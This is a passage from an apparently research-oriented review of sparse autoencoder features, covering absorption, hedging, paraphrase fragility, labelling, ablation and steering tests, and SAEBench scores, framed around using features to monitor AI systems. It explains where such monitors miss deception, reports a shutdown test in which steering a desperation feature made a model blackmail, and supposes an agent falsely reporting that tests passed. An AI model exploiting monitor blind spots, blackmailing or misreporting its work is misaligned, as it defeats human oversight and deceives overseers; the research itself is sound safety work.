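Sensitivity is also easier to achieve than recall. If the French feature fires only on French recipes, the new passages will be French recipes too, and the feature could score 100% while missing every French news report. In that case the label is too broad. A feature with low sensitivity misses texts that closely resemble its own examples, and no rewording of the label would make it a reliable detector.

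### Absorption: "short" does not start with S

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified one reason for such gaps by studying the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words, trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe. No Gemma Scope SAE they tried had features that classified first letters as well as the probes did. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

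One feature looked like a detector for words starting with S, but it didn't fire on "short". Another feature, which fires on forms of the word "short", fired instead, and it had absorbed the information that the word starts with S. Its direction overlapped with the probe for words starting with S only about a fifth as much as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After the team removed the S component from its direction, ablating what remained had no significant effect.

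SAE training encourages this whenever one concept implies another. Let p be the direction for the parent concept ("starts with S") and c the direction for the child ("short"). Suppose they are perpendicular, and that each concept has strength 1 when present. An SAE with one clean feature for each needs both of them for the word "short", at a total strength of 2. Now subtract a share δ of the child from the parent feature's encoder weights, giving p − δc, and add the same share of the parent to the child feature's direction, giving c + δp. On "short", the parent feature now fires with strength 1 − δ and the child feature with strength 1, so the reconstruction is

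(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

This reconstruction is exact for any δ from 0 to 1, but the total strength is 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest when δ = 1 and the parent feature does not fire. The proof allows the child feature's direction to grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, as in most SAE training, the total strength at δ = 1 is √2, about 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 at δ = 0. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another feature, and the team found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

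Reconstruction error doesn't reveal absorption, because the reconstruction is perfect with or without it. Labels don't reveal it either, because each feature's top activations fit its label. The cases where the general feature fails to fire also look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know which child features the SAE learned. Deception could be affected, since it has many specific forms. For example, an SAE with a feature for phishing emails might have a general deception feature that doesn't fire on them.

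### Does the standard score exaggerate absorption?

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked at words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main features for the letter. They ablated the other active features and counted a word as a case of absorption if one feature had a much larger effect on the answer than any other and its direction overlapped at least slightly with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It was above zero in every SAE they tested and higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features.

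The team considers this rate an underestimate because it leaves out cases in which several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature fires weakly instead of not at all. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to a later token, so ablating features at the word itself has little effect. The team therefore suggests a variant that skips the ablation and measures how much of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from features other than the main ones.

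According to kubadvorak's post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a version of this projection score is now the standard one in *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs. The post applies both scores to a different property, whether a word has a capital letter. The projection score detected absorption in 12% of the candidate cases, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation score detected none in 727 cases on Gemma 2 2B or in 273 on Gemma 2 9B. The larger model identified capitals with 91% accuracy, and the ablation score detected absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither a failure at the task nor a broken test explains the zeros.

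kubadvorak concludes that the projection score over-reports when an SAE spreads a concept across several features. The evidence is limited to one well-tested property and one family of models. The zeros are also less decisive than they look, since the ablation score counts only cases in which a single feature dominates, and would miss absorption by several features together.

This dispute matters more for explaining missed firings than for counting them. Someone who relies on a feature to detect capital letters needs to know how often it misses one, whether or not the model uses the feature that fired instead. Similarly, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) leaves the absorption score out of its audit because the score diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't measure general quality.

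### Hedging in small dictionaries

Smaller dictionaries may have less absorption than larger ones, but they have a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When an SAE has room for only one of two correlated concepts, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the second concept into the feature for the first.

In one of the paper's examples, a parent concept occurs alone in 30% of cases and together with its child in 10%, and the SAE has a single feature. If the feature points exactly at the parent, the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.07. The previous section described a similar tilt caused by a limit on the number of active features. This one occurs because the dictionary is too small, so allowing more active features would not help.

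If the two concepts tend to occur together, the mixed feature can fire on the second concept alone, which lowers its precision. If the concepts tend not to occur together, the feature includes a negative component of the second concept, so it fires more weakly when both are present, and its activation may fall below a monitor's threshold.

The team looked for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to SAEs already trained on Gemma 2 2B and continuing training. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose part of what the new features represent. This happened in every SAE tested, from 128 features to 65,536, although much less in the larger ones. In one case, an old feature for the HTML attribute that links to style sheets lost a component to a new feature for style sheets themselves.

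Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their innermost group of features is in effect a very small SAE, so it is more prone to hedging. Changing how heavily each group counts in training improved several scores at once. The researchers who tested this don't expect it to eliminate either absorption or hedging.

### When rewording a text switches a feature off

Absorption and hedging concern which concepts a feature represents, but a feature can also stop firing when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short web texts, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and measured how often features that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase.

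They worked mainly with TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Features that fired on at least half of all activations nearly always survived the rewording. In the group they call rare, which fired on 0.5% to 5% of activations, survival fell from 65% in an SAE with 3,072 features and 32 active at a time to 58.5% in one with 12,288 features and 128 active. To find out which of the two changes was responsible, the team trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three limits on active features:

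| Setting | Values tried | Survival of rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features (k) | 32 / 64 / 128 | 64.5% / 59.1% / 49.7% |
| Dictionary size | 3,072 / 6,144 / 12,288 | 57.5% / 58.9% / 57.0% |

The limit on active features accounts for almost all of the decline, even though raising it also improved the reconstruction.

Features disappear under paraphrase because of the TopK cutoff. A feature just above the cutoff drops out if the new wording raises a few other features past that feature. In one example, a feature ranked 128th, the last place the SAE keeps, on a sentence about a pop group and fell to 155th on the paraphrase. Across all firings in the SAE with 128 active features, the one-eighth closest to the cutoff disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the one-eighth farthest from it. Rare features disappear most often because a larger share of their firings is close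 to the cutoff.

This result seems to contradict Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity rises when more features are active. The two studies probably sampled different firings. Tian and colleagues based their new passages mostly on a feature's strongest activations, which are far from any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues also counted weak firings. With a limit of 32 active features, a feature ranked 100th would not have fired on the original text. A higher limit may therefore mainly add fragile firings to the count, without making the strong ones less reliable.

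The "rare" features in this study are not very rare either. About 11,900 features fired at all in the largest SAE, but roughly 8,800 of them fired too seldom to be included. A feature for something as unusual as sabotage would probably be among those excluded. The team also ran the encoder on the average activation of each text, whereas a monitor would normally check individual tokens. Some features may respond to particular words or grammar, in which case they should stop firing after a paraphrase.

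To help features survive paraphrasing, Huang and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss. The term penalises the SAE when a feature that fired on the original text does not score, on the paraphrase, above the features just below the cutoff. On GPT-2 texts that the team had not used to develop the method, this raised the survival of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A cruder approach, which forced a wider gap at the cutoff, quadrupled the reconstruction error and reduced survival.

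The repair did much less for newer models. Survival rose from 92.9% to 94.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and changed from 64.7% to 63.9% on Gemma 2 9B. Even on GPT-2, the repaired features may simply fire more readily. In a separate check, the share of rare features that survived a true paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share that fired on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%.

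SAEs without a TopK rule have a similar weakness. In a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, each feature has its own threshold for firing. After rewording, the firings closest to the threshold disappeared 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those farthest from it.

### Is the label at fault, or the feature?

When a label predicts a feature's firing badly, the labelling model may have missed the pattern, or there may be no pattern to find. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for telling these cases apart. For each of 16,384 features in an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the tool shows 20 passages that activate the feature, labels from three different language models, and three scores for each label. Three interpretability researchers used it for about two hours each. They judged between 138 and 168 features or pairs of features by hand, and classifiers trained on those judgments sorted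 the rest.

By this method, between 45% and 51% of the features had labels that described them well. Another 43% to 46% fired on texts with no coherent pattern, which is a failure of the SAE. The labelling models missed a real pattern in only about 5% to 9% of features.

Label scores alone would have hidden much of this. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features by score thresholds without human judgment, 58% of the incoherent features in a reference set ended up in the well-explained group. (High label scores are possible even for SAEs trained on random networks, as a later section explains.)

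The percentages are rough. One of the paper's authors compiled the reference set with help from a language model. The researchers' judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on this set, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the classifiers' judgments scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The finding that incoherent features greatly outnumber missed patterns is more reliable, since all three researchers reached it independently.

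If this holds for other SAEs, better labelling can fix only a small part of the problem. Two methods change how features are labelled, but not when they fire. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, improved on one-shot labels with an agent that proposes competing labels and tests each on new prompts. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free text with a structured language, which made labels shorter and more consistent but no more accurate.

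Like ordinary label scores, DECODE can also miss cases where a label applies but the feature doesn't fire, because its users judge a feature mostly by passages on which it fired. They found such gaps only when they compared similar features side by side. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Both features had reasonable labels, and neither looked faulty on its own. The researchers found few such pairs, involving at most 57 features, but the tool compared only features whose directions were fairly similar. The "short" and "starts with S" features might not have been similar enough to be compared.

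All of this concerns honest mistakes, and deliberate manipulation of features or their labels could make a silent or harmless-looking feature even less trustworthy.

### Silence as evidence

Recall almost entirely determines how much reassurance a monitor should take from a feature that doesn't fire. Suppose 10% of the transcripts under review involve deception, and a deception feature almost never fires on the others. If its recall is 90%, the probability of deception drops from 10% to about 1% when the feature doesn't fire. If its recall is 9.5%, like that of the French feature, the probability drops only to 9.1%. The feature could have the same label, the same top activations and nearly the same label score in both cases.

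A feature firing is more informative than a feature not firing, because the usual tests measure precision, or how often the label applies when the feature fires. Researchers still need to check precision on the kind of text under review, since the usual tests use web text, which contains few transcripts of AI systems at work.

Monitors can still detect some of the cases a feature misses. In the first-letter experiment, the S feature did not fire when the model read "short", but the reconstruction still contained the information that the word starts with S. A monitor could have detected this by measuring the reconstruction's component along the S direction instead of checking whether the S feature fired. Checking several paraphrases of a text would help when a feature's activation is near the cutoff, and monitoring a group of related features would help when a specific feature fires in place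 of a general one.

To test whether any of these measures works, a monitor's developers need examples of the concept that they found without using the feature. For deception, they need to collect and label deceptive transcripts, including kinds that the feature's top activations don't suggest. They can also train a linear probe on those transcripts, so they lose part of the SAE's main advantage over probes.

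## Does the model use what the features represent?

A feature that fires whenever its label applies may still have no effect on what the model does, because SAE training does not use the model's output. If a feature fires when the model lies, that shows a correlation. Showing that the model lied because of the feature requires an intervention to test what the model would have done without it.

Suppose that whenever a text is about money, a model adds 1 to its activation along each of two perpendicular directions, a and b, but its later layers use only a. A feature pointing along b detects money perfectly, but removing it does not change the model's output. A linear probe for money could also rely on b, and its accuracy would not reveal that the later layers don't use b.

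A feature may also correlate with something other than the concept in its label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines the kind of feature that researchers select because it fires more on reasoning than on other text. Inserting certain words into unrelated text could make such features fire, and rewording a passage of reasoning could stop them from firing. The paper concludes that many of them track wording.

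### Removing a feature

Ablation subtracts one feature's contribution and leaves everything else in the activation alone, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied this to features that are unusually easy to check, because each responds to a single word and its variants. They tested seven combinations of language model and SAE at every available layer, 208 layers in all. For each feature, they measured how much removing it changed the word's logit, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing these features lowered the logit significantly more than removing random features of similar strength.

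Many of these effects are small. For ordinary nouns, the largest group, the average drop was 0.063, which would cut the odds of the word by about 6% if the other scores stayed the same. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which would cut the odds by about 41%. A feature can therefore pass a significance test and still explain little of any particular output.

Cho and colleagues also measured how far the word fell in a rough readout of the model's predictions at the same layer when they removed a feature. For 96–98% of LlamaScope features, removal no more than doubled the word's rank, which suggests that other features carried the same information. The figure was 62–71% for GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma 2. The team attributes the gap to how developers trained the SAEs, but it tested LlamaScope on different language models, so the models could be responsible. When two sets of SAEs were compared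 on the same model, Gemma 3 1B, the figure was 91% with GemmaScope and 68% with the other set, so how necessary a feature looks does seem to depend on the SAE it came from.

Redundancy makes a negative result hard to interpret. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing only one doesn't change the answer, and a researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

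### Swapping one attribute

A more careful test replaces a feature's strength with one it has on another real text. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset for this from cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of SAE features, F, represents the continent a city is in. The test runs as follows:

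1. Give the model "Paris is in the continent of". It answers "Europe".
2. Give it "Tokyo is a large city" and record the strengths of the features in F.
3. Run the Paris prompt again with Tokyo's strengths in F and everything else unchanged. If the answer becomes "Asia", F carries the continent.
4. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", F carries the language as well.

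The cause score is the share of swaps like step 3 that produce the new city's value, and the isolation score is the share of swaps like step 4 that leave the answer alone. RAVEL averages the two. A swap that does nothing scores 0 and 1, and a swap that turned Paris into Tokyo completely would score 1 and 0, so both would average 0.5. It is better to read the two scores separately. (The average is also noisy, as the next section explains.)

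A perfect score may be impossible, because a model may not store two attributes separately. The best method in the comparison was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to look for a subspace where the swaps work. DAS also did best on the RAVEL task in *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark. This is unsurprising, since an SAE learns its directions without training on the task. SAEs are also at a disadvantage if the decoder's output replaces the activation, because reconstruction error then changes the model's state even before any swap.

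### Why strong steering proves less

Huang and colleagues point out that most conceivable interventions put a model into states that no input would produce. Steering often does this. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes max(0, s − 10), where s is a feature's strength, and that s never exceeds 4 on real text. Then the neuron never fires on real text, so ablating the feature there has no effect through it. Steering the feature to 30 makes the neuron output 20, which could change the subject of the reply through a response that the model never uses on real text.

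Steering strengths in the literature can be very high. One test in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses ten times the strongest feature activation found on the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, a feature that fires on the word "primary" had no visible effect at low strength, but at high strength it made Gemma 2 repeat "school" over and over. The curved concepts described earlier may be another reason steering fails.

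### Features that match a concept and never fire

Researchers usually count a known concept as recovered if some direction in the dictionary is close to it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested how often features that meet this criterion also pass causal tests. He trained a small network to store 32 synthetic concepts in 8 dimensions, and it represented 22 of them. He then trained two SAEs with 128 features each on the network's activations, a good one with 4 active features at a time and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each of the 22 concepts, he found the closest dictionary direction, presented the concept alone, and ablated the matching feature. He also steered with that feature when the concept was absent.

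In the good SAE, ablating a matching feature typically changed that feature's concept about 170 times as much as it changed the other concepts. But 2 of the 22 matching features never fired when their concept was present, even though their directions were almost perfect (cosine similarities above 0.9999). Bal calls such features causally inert. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 were inert.

The abstract overstates the second figure by reporting it as "up to 77%" of features that pass the usual threshold of 0.90. The 17 are out of all 22 closest matches, and the text identifies only one of them as above the threshold. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible procedure, 18 concepts passed the threshold in the poor SAE, and 3 of their features (17%) were inert. The good SAE again had 2 inert features out of 22 (9%). The poor SAE was much better in the repeat than in the original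 runs, where it had recovered only about a tenth of the concepts, so neither percentage is good evidence about SAEs in general.

The good SAE had inert features because the network stored some concepts in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did. The SAE learned one direction for each line, and feature strengths can't be negative, so each of these features fires for only one concept in its pair. Bal counted it as a match for both concepts because he ignored the sign of the similarity, which he describes as the usual practice. Keeping the sign would have exposed both cases before any intervention.

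These features could still be used for steering. Pushing one of them to a negative strength raised the output for its silent concept about 310 times as much as the output for the other concepts. A steering experiment would therefore give an excellent result, even though monitoring the feature would never detect that concept, because the SAE's encoder doesn't activate the feature for it.

Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only 7 concepts had a reasonably close match, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the 7 matching features never fired. With so few matches, the true share of matching features that never fire could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%. For the 7, ablation typically reduced the concept's own words only 1.6 times as much as it affected words for other concepts,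 so its effect was far less specific than in the toy network.

### What a feature detects and what it does

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes what a feature's encoder reads from what its decoder writes, either of which may be interpretable without the other. Labels mostly describe what the encoder reads.

Arad and colleagues measured both what activates features in Gemma 2 and how those features affect the output. They applied the model's final output step directly to each feature's direction and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they steered strongly with the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and checked whether a token on the list became likely. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones,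 and few features had both. A feature's label can therefore accurately describe the texts that activate it even if the feature is of little use for changing what the model writes.

Using an output score still means assuming that a feature promotes much the same words in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They borrowed the distinction between values and pointers from programming. A value-like feature carries information, such as which country a city is in, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase.

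To find pointer-like features, the team built four tasks in which the prompt sets the rules. In one, the model sees a string of random words, then sees the start of it again and has to continue it. The team kept features that fired on at least 90% of a task's examples and fired consistently across different versions of its prompt. This left 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. In all 12 comparisons, ablating these features lowered accuracy more than ablating control groups of the same size with similar firing patterns, but the size of the effect varied. Ablating nine features in the TopK SAE lowered accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18%, while ablating the control groups left it at about 94%. Ablating five features in the ReLU SAE lowered accuracy on the copying task only to 96%, compared with 98% for the controls.

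The team then removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's logits. If a feature always promotes the same words, those changes should point in the same direction, but they did so for only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features. This makes sense for copying, where removing the feature should lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. No list of promoted words can describe such a feature, even though it has a definite function.

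Value-like features, which the team selected with RAVEL's city and country prompts, were hardly more consistent. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 had effects in a single direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects confined to a few directions, which was rare among the pointer-like features. In both populations, the largest group had effects that fitted none of the patterns the team looked for, so part of this result is a failure to find structure in a limited sample from one layer of a small model. The result is still a reason not to expect one steering experiment to show what a feature does in other contexts.

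### Predicting which features will steer

A feature's connections to later features might reveal its role when neither the activating texts nor the promoted words do. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features in an Anthropic model that both fire on the word "green", promote green-related tokens and are in similar layers. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answers "Green". Suppressing one feature changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

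The difference comes from the features' connections. The first feature feeds into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second feeds into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. The team therefore asked the model for the hex code of green, and suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. A test on the grass prompt alone would have suggested that the model did not use this feature.

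To see whether the approach generalises, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different kinds of information. On a scale where 0 means that the right feature always came first and random guessing gives 0.5, the scores were:

| Information about each feature | Score |
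|---|---|
| Top activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding connections helped, but the right feature still ranked 2.4 out of five on average (a score of 0.355), compared with 3 by chance. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the note as preliminary.

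Goel and colleagues also tried this on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. The team interprets the feature as causal in desperation-motivated behaviour. The experiment shows that strengthening the feature can produce blackmail, but not whether the feature is responsible when a model blackmails without steering. Testing that would require ablating the feature in such a case. The same question arises for the persona features that OpenAI found.

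### Steering against simpler methods

If a model used SAE features to control its own output, one might expect steering with those features to work well. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with prompting, fine-tuning and other ways of finding directions. In the test, a model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a concept, such as baseball. A judge model gives each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any one makes the final score 0. The paper reports that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

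Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features because it selected them by their labels. They reran the SAE test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a high enough output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
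| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it appeared before they filtered any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain that part. Compared with their own unfiltered result, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They also report that the filtered SAE reached 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, but ReFT-r1 scored higher, and the filtered SAE reached 87% of its score. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter. For the other concepts,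 a user has no SAE feature to steer with but can still write a prompt.

Later work improved the selection further. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models. On all three, features chosen by how they changed the model's confidence in its tokens gave better steering than features chosen by output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering towards it.

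*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) complicates the idea that activations are a poor guide to a feature's effect on output. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features in Gemma 2 9B using post tags from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. A feature got a tag only if its firing matched the tag with good precision and recall, and they kept the 50 best matches for each site. For several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had on the original benchmark. They also filtered features by output score, but skipping this step made only a modest difference. Earlier failures may therefore have come partly from labels based on top activations, which ignore recall.

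The comparison with LoRA is rough, because Jørgensen and Hansen used their own concepts and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Prompting also scored higher on these simpler concepts than on the original ones, and it still outscored the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking labels than in production.

Gains from steering also depend on the starting prompt. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which researchers amplified sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B. This raised the model's score at classifying film reviews from 45 to 82 with the worst of four prompts, but added only 3 points to a score of 86 with the best. Reporting only the worst prompt would have made the features look far more powerful.

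As of 2026, well-chosen SAE features can compete with some trained methods for controlling a model, but prompting still works better. Prompting's advantage is a good reason to use it for control. It is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the features, because developers train models to follow prompts, and a feature may contribute to a behaviour without being able to produce it alone.

### When can one say "because"?

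Suppose an AI agent reports that its code passed every test when one had failed, and a feature labelled "false reassurance" was active while it wrote the report. An auditor wants to claim that the feature caused the false report.

The auditor could first set the feature to the strength it has in similar transcripts where the agent admits a failure. If the agent still claims success, this feature alone didn't cause the false claim, though a group containing it might have. If the agent now admits the failure, the auditor should change other active features by a similar amount. If those changes also remove the false claim, almost any disturbance would have removed it.

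The rest of the report should also stay much the same. Ablating a feature for test results might remove the false claim only because the agent no longer mentions tests, which wouldn't make that feature the cause of the dishonesty. RAVEL's isolation score guards against this kind of mistake. The reverse swap is also useful evidence, since giving an honest run the feature strength from the dishonest one should produce a false report without extreme values.

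These tests need to work on transcripts that were not used to choose the feature, including reworded ones. They would then support the claim that activity along this direction made the difference in cases of this kind. They would not show that "false reassurance" is the right description, because the feature might instead represent haste or a habit of ending reports on a positive note. The auditor would have to find cases where these explanations predict different results, as Goel and colleagues did with the hex code for green.

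## Can the standard scores tell a good sparse autoencoder from a bad one?

The tests in the last few sections take a lot of work, and most apply to only one feature or concept at a time. Researchers choosing between sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or trying to show that a new design is better, usually rely on summary scores instead. *SAEBench*, the standard collection, has eight. A high score can support a safety claim only if an SAE with poor features would get a low one, and researchers have tested in several ways whether it would.

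### What SAEBench measures

Earlier sections described four of the eight scores: loss recovered, label scores, absorption and RAVEL. A fifth measures unlearning, for which researchers set biology-related features to negative strengths and check how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology. Its accuracy on other subjects must stay almost unchanged. The other three are k-sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

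k-sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers average each feature's strength over each text and pick the k features whose averages differ most between French texts and others. They then train a linear probe that can see only those k features, and the score is its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks of this kind, about professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. The usual choice is k = 1, so that the score shows how well a single feature captures the concept.

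Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on texts in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it picks up gender as well as profession. They then set to zero the N features most closely tied to gender and test the probe on texts where gender and profession are unrelated:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased)

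A_biased is the probe's accuracy before the change, A_ablated is its accuracy afterwards, and A_clean is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the profession. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5, because removing the features closed half of the gap.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. Researchers train one probe for each of five professions, zero out the N features that matter most for one profession, and measure how much each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted profession minus the average fall for the others. If removing the "dentist" features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, that case contributes 0.18 to the score. A high score suggests that different concepts have separate features.

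The SAEBench team applied these tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores but reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and label scores, but for most designs they made absorption worse and lowered SCR. The team therefore advises against combining the scores into one number. The scores may disagree because SAEs have different strengths, or because some of the scores don't measure quality well.

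### Scores on a network with random weights

If a score reflects what a language model has learned, it should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained initial version and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that no feature could track a word.

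They trained TopK SAEs on all these versions and had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. In the smallest models, features from random networks got somewhat lower label scores, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model. In the larger models, their scores were close to those of features from the trained network, and reconstruction was often similar. Only the control scored near chance. Label scores also changed little with the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, a very small SAE with only four active features reconstructed activations much worse than the standard one, but its label scores were about the same.

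A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it still treats the same word in much the same way each time. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of what the text contains and the columns of D are the corresponding directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, the same sparse list with new directions. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in toy tests Heap and colleagues found that random networks could preserve this sparse structure and perhaps even sharpen it. An SAE trained on a random network can therefore find a feature for the word "papers" or "trainers" that accurately describes the activations, even though the network didn't learn it.

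The team did find that trained and random networks differed in how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate labels, as one would expect if they represented abstract concepts. In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute. They also say their result doesn't imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find such things.

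The SAEBench team ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B with more of its scores. The SAEs on the trained model did much better than those on the random network at sparse probing and SCR, only slightly better on labels, and worse on TPP. The team warns that the TPP comparison may be misleading because probes on the random network start from a lower accuracy. An ordinary probe with access to the full activation still reached 84% on the random network, compared with 94% on the trained one, so most of what the probing tasks require must be available from the words alone.

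If a feature labelled "deception" responds only to words such as "lied" and "fraud", the label may predict very well when it fires, and a similar feature could exist in a network that has no concept of deception.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They trained three restricted versions alongside ordinary SAEs:

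- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, while training adjusts the encoder as usual.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each feature responds to stay random, while training adjusts the firing thresholds and the directions.

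If the standard scores depend on having learned the right features, all three should do much worse than a fully trained SAE. The paper reports that they nearly match it: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts with RAVEL. Those figures don't all come from the same restricted version, however. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds, were:

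| Version | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

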